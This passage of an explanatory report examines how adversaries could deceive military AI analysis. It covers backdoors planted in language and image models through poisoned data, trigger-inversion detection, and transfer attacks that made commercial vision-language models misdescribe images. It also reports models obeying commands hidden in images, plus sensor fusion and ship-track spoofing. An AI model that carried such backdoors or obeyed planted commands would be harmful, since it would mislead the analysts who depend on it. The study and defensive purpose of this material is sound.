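L is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1. There are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the planted behaviour to the task and to the trigger. When q is 1 and a and c have illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76.

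Clarke and colleagues told a language model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, it answered in German to 72 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael. A filter looking for German words in the training data would have found none.

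An agency that tests a supplier's data on its own could therefore find nothing wrong, then complete the backdoor by adding its own clean pictures of the same vehicles. But the experiments used small models and poison the researchers designed themselves. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened the poison. They suggest removing marks that identify where each example came from, since these can act as triggers, but haven't tested this defence.

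### Poisoning compared with evasion

Strom compared evasion and poisoning on simulated data. A simple classifier drew a straight line between two groups of points. For evasion, he calculated how far a point had to move to end up on the wrong side of the line. For poisoning, he left that point alone and calculated how far one training point had to move to shift the line past it. Over 10,000 trials, the training point had to move about 165 times farther on average.

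A simplified example shows why. Suppose each group has 80 training points and the boundary lies halfway between the two groups' averages. Moving one training point by 160 units moves its group's average by 2 and the boundary by 1. Moving the target past the boundary might take only 1 unit. But a deceiver who could influence all 80 points in a group would need to move each by only 2 units to have the same effect on the boundary. Strom's ratio therefore shows how little one training example can do, and is less informative about a deceiver who stages dozens of scenes.

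Poisoning also reduced the classifier's accuracy to an average of 77.5 percent of its former level. A classifier that had been right 95 percent of the time would then be right about 74 percent of the time, a drop that an ordinary test would reveal. Backdoors avoid detection by such a test because they leave results almost unchanged when the trigger is absent. One successful poisoning attack can affect every later picture, whereas evasion requires a disguise for each vehicle.

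### Models from outside suppliers

Few agencies train every model from scratch. They often start with a public or commercial model and adapt it with their own examples. Early experiments cited by Reese and colleagues showed that a backdoor in an image classifier can survive this kind of adaptation. An attacker who tampers with the original model doesn't need access to the agency's data. Researchers have uploaded altered models under names resembling trusted ones to show that users could download them by mistake.

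Poisoning can do more than cause wrong labels. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs commands on someone else's computer. The paper is about coding agents, but an analysis agent with permission to run programs could expose an intelligence archive in the same way.

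Reese and colleagues report that public collections of models have already contained files with malicious code, but those files didn't use hidden triggers. Researchers who ran their backdoor detectors on public models found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

Johns Hopkins APL described the teddy-bear backdoor as "completely undetectable, for now". Detection has improved since then, largely through TrojAI, a programme that IARPA started in 2020. Its evaluators built more than 19,000 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams competed to identify which models had them.

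Some teams looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights, which worked best on small models. The most successful approach was trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer for many inputs. If an unusually small pattern does this, the model probably has a backdoor.

The table gives the best trigger inversion results that Reese and colleagues list for six of the test rounds. The score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen model with a backdoor as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.50.

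| Type of model | Date of round | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Text question answering | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Object detector | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Object detector | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic classifier | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language model | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models came from a test set of only 12 models, whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. Four detectors earned that score. The evaluators later ran them on models with less reliable backdoors, where their results varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. In a question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

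False alarms were a persistent problem. Trigger inversion may find a pattern that reliably causes errors even in a clean model, such as one that has learned to associate cows with grass. Half the models in the test sets had backdoors, which made the problem look less serious than it would be in practice. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector that finds 90 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean models will flag about 100 clean models for every model that has a backdoor.

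Finding a backdoor doesn't make the model safe to use. Reese and colleagues call completely removing one an unsolved problem, so an agency may have to discard a model it depends on.

Newer detectors do well against simple triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 language models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20 percent. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that found part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, without running the models. The method missed both backdoors when the attacker had trained the model to evade it. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 poisoned models, with up to 70 billion parameters,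 for testing detectors.

All these methods search for a trigger, but a model that has learned a false routine at a truck depot doesn't have one, and neither does a model trained without examples of a radar's wartime mode.

### Poison that never reaches the model

In laboratory studies, attackers put their examples directly into the training data, but someone who stages a scene on an airfield needs a satellite to photograph it, the agency to select the picture for training, and an analyst to give it the label the attacker expects.

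Suppose an army stages 400 scenes. Satellites capture one in five, the agency selects a quarter of those pictures for training, and analysts label half of the selected pictures as the army hoped. Only 10 of the 400 scenes then poison the training data as intended. The other 10 selected pictures may help the defender, because a picture of a plywood aircraft labelled "decoy" helps train the detector to recognise decoys.

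Strom found that an attacker who knew only the general distribution of the training data was at a considerable disadvantage to one who had the exact data. Bribing a contractor who labels pictures would avoid much of the uncertainty about the data, but Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of such infiltration has been studied less than that of poisoning the public web. The agency may also replace the model before the deceiver needs the planted error.

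The deceiver can't easily check whether the poison worked. Displaying the trigger to see how the defender reacts would put the trigger in the defender's pictures. A lack of reaction could mean that the backdoor worked, that no satellite was overhead, or that an analyst noticed the trigger and kept quiet.

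## Rehearsing a deception on models anyone can use

A deceiver who can't test a disguise on the defender's software can try it on other software. Anyone can download image classifiers and language models or pay to use commercial ones, so the deceiver can keep adjusting the disguise until it fools them. Researchers call these stand-ins surrogate models. An attack transfers if it also fools a model the attacker didn't use to develop it.

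### Why models share weaknesses

Training leads a model to use whatever features help it give the right labels. If wheels and straight edges distinguish trucks from bushes in one collection of pictures, they will probably do so in a similar collection. Two models trained separately on similar pictures therefore rely on many of the same features, and a change that disguises those features can fool both.

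The toy truck detector described earlier shows how little the models need to have in common. Its weights were all +0.01 or −0.01, and the attack lowered the truck's score by 1. Suppose the defender's model has the same design, but its weights match the surrogate's at only a share p of the pixels and have the opposite sign at the rest. An attack computed on the surrogate lowers the defender's score by

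p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If p is 0.5, as it would be by chance, the attack does nothing. If p is 0.7, the score falls by 0.4, about 40 times the typical effect of random changes. The detector would still find a truck that had scored 0.8.

Using several surrogates makes the attack stronger. Suppose three surrogates each match the defender's model at 70 percent of the pixels, and the deceiver changes each pixel in the direction that most of them indicate. If their mismatches are independent, the majority matches the defender's model at 78 percent of the pixels, and the score falls by 0.57. With eleven surrogates, the majority matches at 92 percent and the score falls by 0.84, which hides the truck. Eleven near-copies of one surrogate would work hardly better than one, because their mismatches would fall on the same pixels.

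Real models also differ in architecture, the arrangement of their layers and connections. Frontiers Journals' *An approach for enhancing adversarial transferability based on common knowledge learning* (2025) notes that attacks transfer especially poorly between different architectures.

### RAND's test of attacker knowledge

At RAND, Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the target model. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories such as cats, frogs and trucks. The classifier labelled 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the gradient once and shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error.

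| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

An attacker with no knowledge still did 85 percent of the damage that full knowledge allowed. Random guessing among ten labels would be right 10 percent of the time, so even the weakest attack left the classifier not much better than chance. In another run, the team blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a difference between the two sides' cameras. The classifier's accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent.

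Results on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence about military systems, though. Its pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, and each shows one main object that always fits one of ten labels. A satellite detector searches millions of pixels for an object that may not be there, and may have to tell one kind of truck from another. RAND's attacker also trained surrogates to recognise the same ten things as the target, a closer match than an army could expect if it had never seen the defender's imagery. And the attack changed every pixel of a digital file, which is impossible to do by painting a vehicle.

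The classifier was poor by current standards, since good ones label more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A stronger attack that recalculates the gradient many times might benefit more from full knowledge, which would widen the gap between the top and bottom rows. Zhang and colleagues call the model and data simplistic, and recommend that the Pentagon repeat the test on the models it uses.

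They also tried two defences. One was to split the training data into three parts, train a model on each, and keep two models in reserve in case someone stole the first. Each model had seen less data, and its accuracy under the no-knowledge attack was only 10 to 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on everything. The other was to shuffle each picture's pixels in a way that would be hard for the attacker to copy. This made the attacks much less effective however much the attacker knew, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy when not under attack by 20 percent.

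### Making a commercial model describe another picture

Commercial models that accept pictures are much larger than RAND's classifier, and their developers keep the architecture and training data secret. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, nevertheless fooled several of them with attacks developed entirely on public models. They wanted a commercial model to describe a picture x as if it were a different picture t, so they looked for a change d that solves

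maximise (1/m) Σ cos(f_j(c(x + d)), f_j(c′(t))), with each value in d at most 16/255

The sum runs over m surrogates. Each surrogate f_j turns a picture into a list of numbers, and cos measures how similar two lists are, as it does in text search. The functions c and c′ cut out random parts of the two pictures and enlarge them. The limit lets each colour value change by up to about 6 percent of its range.

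At each step, the program takes new random crops, averages the similarity over the surrogates, adjusts the pixel values slightly to raise that average, and undoes any change beyond the limit. Li and colleagues repeated this 300 times per picture. Their surrogates were three versions of CLIP, a public model that learned to match pictures with captions. Each version divides a picture into squares, and the versions with small squares contributed fine detail to the attack while the one with large squares contributed overall shape. Success fell by 40 percent with a single surrogate.

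An attack counted as successful if the model's description of the altered picture was similar enough to its description of the target picture. A second measure was how many of the keywords listed for the target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake", appeared in the description of the altered picture.

| Target model | Successful attacks | At least half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
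| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 53% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 16% | 3% |

The last column matters most to a deceiver who needs a specific false report. An altered photograph might easily make GPT-4o mention aircraft, but would rarely make it report two fighters outside an open hangar. Hiding something requires less precision, because a vague description could be enough to keep a missile launcher out of a summary. When earlier attacks failed to produce the chosen description, the models sometimes gave a vague one, with words like "blurry" or "abstract". Gemini did so in 45 to 76 percent of these failures, depending on the attack.

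Smaller changes transferred much less often. With the limit halved to 8/255, the attack succeeded 82 percent of the time against GPT-4o but only 5 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A deceiver can alter a photograph before posting it online, where an intelligence agency may collect it, but can't alter the pixels in a satellite's camera. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested altered pictures on the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. In one example, all three described a picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. The examples give no success rate, but they show that the alterations can survive whatever processing these services apply to uploads.

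### Tests on the models of 2026

The 2025 attack works less well on OpenAI's recent models and better on Anthropic's. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it succeeded 40 percent of the time against both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and 85 percent against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

They traced much of the attack's inefficiency to the random cuttings. The surrogates divide each cutting into a fixed grid of squares, so moving the cutting by even a few pixels changes what every square contains. Two cuttings that largely overlapped gave almost unrelated gradients, and successive steps pulled in different directions. The improved attack averages the gradients of K cuttings at each step. If σ² is the variance of one gradient and ρ the average correlation between their random parts, the variance of the average is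 at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × ρ × σ²

If ρ is 0.2, for example, averaging over ten cuttings reduces the variance to 28 percent of its original value, and averaging over a hundred reduces it only to 21 percent. This fits the team's finding that ten cuttings gave most of the benefit. Averaging, together with a more varied set of surrogates and other changes, raised success to 60 percent against GPT-6 Astra, 61 percent against GPT-6.1 Sol and 97 percent against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

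Another team obtained much lower success rates with the improved attack. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compares it with two others on 1,000 pairs of pictures per model. The improved attack succeeded at most 25 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna. The paper's own attack reached 55.7 percent against Luna and averaged 66.7 percent over five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A deceiver who knows only that the defender uses "a GPT model" therefore can't predict the success rate with any precision.

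Some attacks try to improve the results from a single surrogate by correcting for its peculiarities. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports that this raised success from 53 to 68 percent against Claude 3.5 and from 59 to 67 percent against GPT-4o. The attack only had to make the caption fit the picture badly, which is easier than producing a chosen description, as Li and colleagues did with 29 percent success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

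### When different models make the same mistake

Models also share errors when they read text. Repetition swayed all 13 open models that Schuster and colleagues tested, so a deceiver could have discovered the trick on any one of them and expected it to work on the other 12.

Other tricks work much better on some models than on others. In tests by Metales and colleagues, a single false report seldom worked on Llama 3.2 but nearly always worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so someone who rehearsed only on Llama would have abandoned the deception.

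Models can also acquire errors by learning from one another's answers. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a test in which researchers led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences bypassed the usual safeguards of Chinese models and asked the models about their origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave its name as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These answers could come from deliberate copying or from training on web pages full of chatbot conversations. Either way, the models learned the error from the output of another company's model.

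Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose a defender has two models summarise every document and accepts any statement on which they agree. If each model gets 20 percent of statements wrong and their errors are independent, both get 4 percent wrong. If half of one model's errors also occur in the other, both get 10 percent wrong. An attacker who develops a deception on several surrogate models raises that figure further by looking for errors the models share.

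### How close a public model is to the defender's

Published research sometimes reveals which models a defender's contractors are testing. BBN's experiments with telephone calls, for example, relied on Whisper and GPT-4o, which anyone can use. The agencies may run other models. OpenAI's policies forbid intelligence and national-security uses without the company's approval, according to Cheung, so an approved customer may receive settings that differ from the public's.

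Further training doesn't necessarily remove a weakness. Li and colleagues tested versions of commercial models that their developers had trained to reason at length before answering. The attack succeeded 94 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1, 35 percent against the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 81 percent against that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each rate was within three percentage points of the rate for the ordinary version. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning happens only in text, while both versions process pictures similarly. If an agency trains a public model to write better reports but doesn't change how it processes images, attacks on pictures will probably still work.

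Retraining the image-processing part on classified pictures should make more difference. As a rough guide to how much, two attacks in *ADVEDM* (2025) succeeded about 20 and 30 percent less often against unknown commercial models than in tests where the attacker had partial knowledge of the target. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) likewise reports that attacks transfer less well to commercial models because those models differ more from the surrogates. It also suggests that many attacks distort the single list of numbers that summarises a whole picture, whereas large models use evidence from each part of the picture.

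The software around a model can matter as much as its training. RAND protected a classifier by shuffling pixels in a secret order, without changing the kind of model it used. An agency that enlarges, crops or filters its images in an unusual way gets some of the same protection, even if the deceiver has an exact copy of the model.

### Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher". Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but an outsider can also use it to build a surrogate. *Black-box Transfer Attack Method Based on Substitute Models* (Zeng and Fang, 2025) describes how to do this without the target's training data. The attacker uses a program to generate artificial training examples and distils a substitute model with them. Attacks developed on the substitute then transfer to the original.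 Wallace and colleagues' copies of translation services made better surrogates than an ordinary translation model did.

The US government says copying commercial models has become a large business. In April 2026 the White House accused mostly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges. One of the six, MiniMax, redirected its questions to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release,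 according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The agencies complain that these companies use the answers to train competing models. We can infer from the research on surrogates that a copy could also be used to rehearse deceptions. Unlike the original, it would give a deceiver gradients and unlimited tests that the original's developer can't see. But the abilities listed in the warning are mostly in reasoning, programming and writing. A copy that imitates Claude's reasoning may be a good surrogate for testing a planted report but a poor one for testing an altered photograph, because text answers reveal little about how Claude processes pixels.

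Cheung provides more direct evidence of military interest. Researchers from two Chinese military universities and an undisclosed army unit distilled several teacher models into a proxy for a black-box model, then built tools to attack the proxy. Cheung sees this as preparation for copying more models, but the title of the researchers' paper, "Black-box attack method based on improved knowledge distillation", suggests that attacking the target was an aim in itself. Another group, from Nanjing University of Science and Technology, hid written commands in images of tanks and warships. GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly obeyed them, so this group didn't need a proxy to rehearse on.

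The US agencies advise AI companies to watch for unusual patterns of use and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying. According to SecureWorld, the alterations could include shallower reasoning and changes of style, and the company would make them without telling the customer. A deceiver who built a surrogate from the altered answers could be misled by it, although the agencies say the Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. A defender's model on a closed network is safer still, because outsiders can't question it.

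### What a successful rehearsal leaves unknown

Improving an attack's results on the surrogates can worsen its results on the target model. When Li and colleagues compared whole pictures instead of random parts, the altered picture came closest to the target picture by the surrogates' measure, but the attack fooled the commercial models least often because it had adapted too closely to the surrogates. A careful deceiver would keep one model out of development and use it only for a final test. This gives a fairer estimate of how well the attack will work, provided that the defender's model resembles the one kept back.

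The deceiver also has to guess the sensor's settings. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone hiding a vehicle controls neither the camera angle nor how the defender rescales the image, and a printed pattern loses much of its effect outdoors. Even if the deceiver simulates the camera perfectly, the alert threshold remains unknown. A disguise that lowers a launcher's score from 0.9 to 0.4 works against a detector with a threshold of 0.5 but fails against one with a threshold of 0.3. Later checks are just as hard to anticipate. The defender may run a second detector or have a person look at the image, and the deceiver can't test the disguise on that person beforehand.

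Rehearsals also go out of date. A deceiver might prepare altered photographs using a method that fooled GPT-4o 95 percent of the time, but the defender might then switch to GPT-6 Astra, which the same method fooled 40 percent of the time. The defender has no reason to announce the switch or to reveal whether the deception worked. If a launcher reaches its hiding place without being attacked, the deception may have fooled the detector, or the defender may have followed the launcher there and decided to keep watching.

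## Whether combining several sensors defeats a deception aimed at one

A pattern that hides a launcher's roof from a camera doesn't change the launcher's radar echo or silence its crew's radio, so a defender who collects images, radar echoes and radio signals can compare them. Engineers use the term fusion for combining evidence from several sensors or sources into one judgement. Fusion protects well against a deception aimed at one sensor when the sensors err independently and no single false report can outweigh the rest.

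### Combining data, features or decisions

Software can combine evidence from several sensors at three stages, which Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) call early, mid-level and late fusion in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. Early fusion combines raw data. For example, a program might add a radar image of an airfield to a photograph as an extra layer, alongside the red, green and blue ones, and have one network analyse them all. The two images have to line up. If the radar image is ten metres off, one truck's echo falls on the truck parked beside it. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack on this alignment that combines a camouflaged patch with a shift in the target's apparent position in the infrared image.

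In mid-level fusion, a separate network for each sensor turns that sensor's data into learned features, which are lists of numbers that describe the scene. Another network, trained on the features from all the sensors together, finds the object.

In late fusion, each sensor usually has its own detector, and a rule combines the detectors' decisions. An analyst can then see which sensor raised the alarm, but each detector may discard weak evidence before the rule can combine it. If the camera and radar detectors each give a launcher a score of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, neither reports it, although two weak signs in the same place may be good evidence together.

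### Rules for three sensors

The standard way to combine independent reports is to add their log-likelihood ratios:

ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + Σ ln[P(x_i | target) / P(x_i | no target)]

Here x_i is the report from sensor i. Each ratio compares how likely that report is with and without a target, so its logarithm is positive if the report is more likely with a target and negative if it is less likely.

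Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each detect 90 percent of launchers and raise a false alarm at 1 percent of empty places. If 100 places in a million contain a launcher, the log-odds that a given place contains one start at −9.2. Each alarm adds ln(0.90/0.01), or 4.5, and each sensor that raises no alarm adds ln(0.10/0.99), or −2.3. Two alarms out of three bring the total to −2.5, a probability of only 8 percent, because launchers are so rare. Three alarms bring it to 4.3, or about 99 percent.

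Adding the terms is correct only if the sensors' errors are independent. Where there is a launcher, a miss by the camera must not make a miss by the radar more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms where there is none.

Many systems simply count alarms. The table shows what happens to the same three sensors when a deceiver blinds one, so it never raises an alarm, or spoofs one, so it always raises an alarm at an empty place the deceiver has chosen.

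| Alarms required | Launchers detected | Detected with one sensor blinded | False alarms | False alarms with one sensor spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 99% | 3% | 100% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 81% | 0.03% | 2% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

If an alarm from any one of the three sensors is enough, blinding one raises the miss rate only from 0.1 to 1 percent, but spoofing one at 5,000 empty places causes 5,000 false alarms. Requiring two alarms cuts these to about 100, but blinding one sensor then hides almost a fifth of the launchers. So the defender can't choose the best rule without guessing whether the opponent will hide launchers or fake them. A defender who notices that the camera has been blinded can accept an alarm from either of the other two sensors and again detect 99 percent of launchers, with a false alarm rate of 2 percent.

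### RAND's argument and the Uber accident

Zhang and colleagues at RAND designed their study around a defender who looks for a valuable target using photographs, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted communications, and has people review the detections. They argue that combining these sources would probably defeat attacks on such a system because each attack works on only one type of sensor. They cite an interview with an expert from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on the promise of multiple sensors, but they didn't test the combination in an experiment.

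Zhang and colleagues examined an accident in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road at night. The car carried a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. The researchers note that two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. They recommend software that keeps a running list of objects and matches each new detection to it, even if the label has changed. Uber later made a similar change, and the American accident investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

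Nobody was trying to deceive the car, so the accident shows only that several sensors can fail together by chance. RAND's argument is most convincing for the three sensors in its own scenario, because light, radar echoes and radio transmissions have little in common. But a deceiver doesn't need a sophisticated attack on each sensor. A crew can defeat the receiver by keeping radio silence. If the crew also halves the camera's detection rate with a patch, a system that requires two alarms detects the launcher about 40 percent of the time (0.45 × 0.90). A system that accepts any alarm still detects it 94.5 percent of the time.

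### One altered input in a jointly trained model

When a system counts alarms, one sensor can change at most one vote. A network that has learned to combine features has no such limit, and experiments on self-driving cars show that it can fail badly as a result.

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) gave a car detector a photograph, a distance map from lidar, and a distance map calculated from a pair of cameras. With full knowledge of the model, they altered one of these inputs at a time, changing each value by up to 6 percent of its range. The table gives the average precision for cars.

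| Input attacked | Features combined | Outputs averaged | With the team's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 93.6 | 90.6 |
| Photograph | 14.3 | 12.6 | 85.1 |
| Lidar distances | 1.6 | 3.2 | 87.8 |
| Camera distances | 3.6 | 3.1 | 89.8 |

Two intact inputs hardly helped because the team averaged raw scores, which have no upper or lower limit. Suppose two sensors each give a truck a score of +3, which corresponds to a probability of 95 percent, and the attack drives the third score down to −20. The average is −4.7, so the software misses the truck. If the software first converted the scores to probabilities, the average would be 63 percent and it would still detect the truck. Capping each sensor's contribution has a similar effect, but it also ignores some very strong evidence that is genuine.

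In *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, Kim and Ghosh (2019) designed a fused model to tolerate corruption in one source, but left experiments with deliberate attacks to others. When Yang and colleagues adapted the design, under attack its average precision in detecting cars was between 4 and 9, and it did worse than an ordinary model even without an attack.

Their own defence trains an extra network to compare the features from the three inputs and estimate the probability that each one disagrees with the others. The model then mixes four versions of the fusion step in proportion to those probabilities. One version uses all three inputs, and the other three each leave out a different one. The extra network identified the attacked input 94 to 98 percent of the time, even though the attacks were designed with the defence in mind.

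The defence did worse on kitchen videos, which required comparing pictures, motion and sound. It identified the attacked input 73 to 89 percent of the time and correctly classified only 67 percent of unaltered clips as unattacked. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the inputs having less information in common. A satellite photograph and an intercepted call have even less in common, so the defence may be of little use for RAND's three sensors. The team left attacks on two inputs at once for later work, though on a real street, paint on a car could alter both the photograph and the distances calculated from the cameras.

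A printed patch can exploit the same weakness. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six models that combine a camera with lidar, none of which used late fusion. They altered only the camera images, although lidar usually contributes more to such models. A patch on the target lowered its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. With a camera-only model, the score fell from 0.955 to 0.095, so the untouched lidar gave little protection. Two of the six models also missed objects near a patch on the road, while the other four were unaffected. For a physical test, they photographed three pedestrians in a scene with a printed patch and combined the photographs with lidar data from an existing recording. The average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

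When a model is trained on several sensors, one sensor's data can dominate the training and leave the model fragile if that sensor fails, according to *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025). Zhou and colleagues found such an imbalance in five models that combine a camera with radar. Moderate blurring and distortion of the pictures severely degraded the results, while disturbing the radar data did much less harm. The models depended on the detailed pictures and heavily filtered the sparse radar points. The radar would therefore be a poor target for a deceiver and of little help to a defender whose camera failed.

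A model can rely much more on one sensor than another without this showing in its accuracy. *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks* (2023) compared early and late fusion on overhead images with visible and near-infrared bands. The classifiers were almost equally accurate, but those with late fusion relied far more on the infrared band. A defender would have to disturb each band separately to find out which one a model relies on.

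### Altering one satellite image to change the reading of another

The closest recent experiment on satellite and aerial images used images from two dates instead of two sensors. Change-detection software compares an earlier image with a later one, marks what has changed, and labels the ground before and after, for instance as field and then building. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, tested six such models on four image collections. They changed each pixel value by at most 2/255, less than 1 percent of its range.

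Altering only the earlier image lowered the accuracy score for the later, untouched one by 30 to 59 percent, depending on the model, and altering only the later image lowered the score for the earlier one by 25 to 58 percent. So if someone alters a new image of an airfield, a model that processes it together with last year's image can misread both, even if the defender kept last year's image in a secure archive.

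Yu and colleagues had full knowledge of the models and changed digital files, so their experiment shows how an error spreads through a joint model but gives little evidence of how easily an army could cause such an error. Attacks developed on one model worked considerably less well on another.

Keeping the detectors separate prevents that spread but has drawbacks. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) used one detector for visible and another for infrared aerial images of vehicles. The infrared detector alone had an F1 score of 0.680, on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed vehicles and false alarms. Most ways of combining the two detectors scored about 0.67, and requiring them to agree lowered the score. Without an attack, the defender gained nothing from fusion in this test. A majority vote also can't resolve a disagreement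 between two detectors.

### Warships that existed only in the data

Ship tracking provides the best public example of one source exposing another's false report. Most large ships on international voyages must broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. AIS has no encryption or authentication, so a receiver can't check who sent a message.

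In February 2021, AIS data showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres, but the Swedish navy said the positions were false. The analyst Bjorn Bergman found a pattern in the false messages and searched for it in a worldwide archive. He reports in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* that almost a hundred naval vessels, mostly American and European, had tracks with the same pattern between August 2020 and July 2021.

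Bergman then looked for satellite images of the reported positions taken at the reported times. The radar satellite Sentinel-1 reliably shows ships longer than 50 metres, even through cloud. On 18 September 2020 it showed nothing where AIS placed the 100-metre American survey ship Bruce C. Heezen, although two fishing trawlers of 35 and 27 metres were visible nearby. A day earlier, AIS had placed the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships off Ireland, but a satellite photograph showed none of the six.

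He confirmed false positions for 15 vessels from seven countries. He also compared images with the same vessels' normal AIS tracks, and each time the image showed a ship where AIS placed it. This makes it unlikely that the satellites had missed ships at the false positions. But many of the suspicious tracks didn't coincide with any image. Sentinel-1 images a given place in Europe only about every other day, so someone who knows its timetable can make a false ship appear and vanish between passes.

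A real ship can also broadcast a false position. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) examines the Skipper, a 333-metre tanker. Sentinel-1 radar showed no ship at the position the tanker was broadcasting early on 6 July. That proves the broadcast was false, but finding the tanker requires searching other images. Scientific American reports a successful search, in which satellite images showed a tanker near Venezuela while it was broadcasting a position off Guyana in late October. The tanker was later seized. Radar can also reveal ships that broadcast nothing, because they appear as echoes with no matching broadcast. A missing broadcast is weak evidence that a warship is hiding, because warships have never been required to broadcast.

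Analysts exposed these tracks by investigating when two sources conflicted. Counting how many sources showed a track could have misled them, because websites that collect AIS data pass it on to other providers, so a false track can appear on several services at once.

Another clue was that only antennas on land, and no satellites, had picked up the suspicious tracks. One antenna in Poland seemed to have received a signal from a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away, though the usual range is at most about 60 miles. Bergman doesn't know how the tracks entered the data. He told Euronews (2021) that someone can simulate a track and insert it into the data stream from a land receiver, in which case there is no false radio signal for another sensor to detect.

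### When one sensor directs the others

Satellites can't photograph everything in detail, so agencies use one sensor to decide where to point another. Suppose a radar satellite searches a region and a camera satellite photographs only the places where the radar raised an alarm. With the detection rates used above, the pair finds 81 percent of launchers and raises very few false alarms. But if the deceiver blinds the radar, the pair finds none, even though the camera still works. If the camera also searched the whole region, it would still find 90 percent of launchers without the radar.

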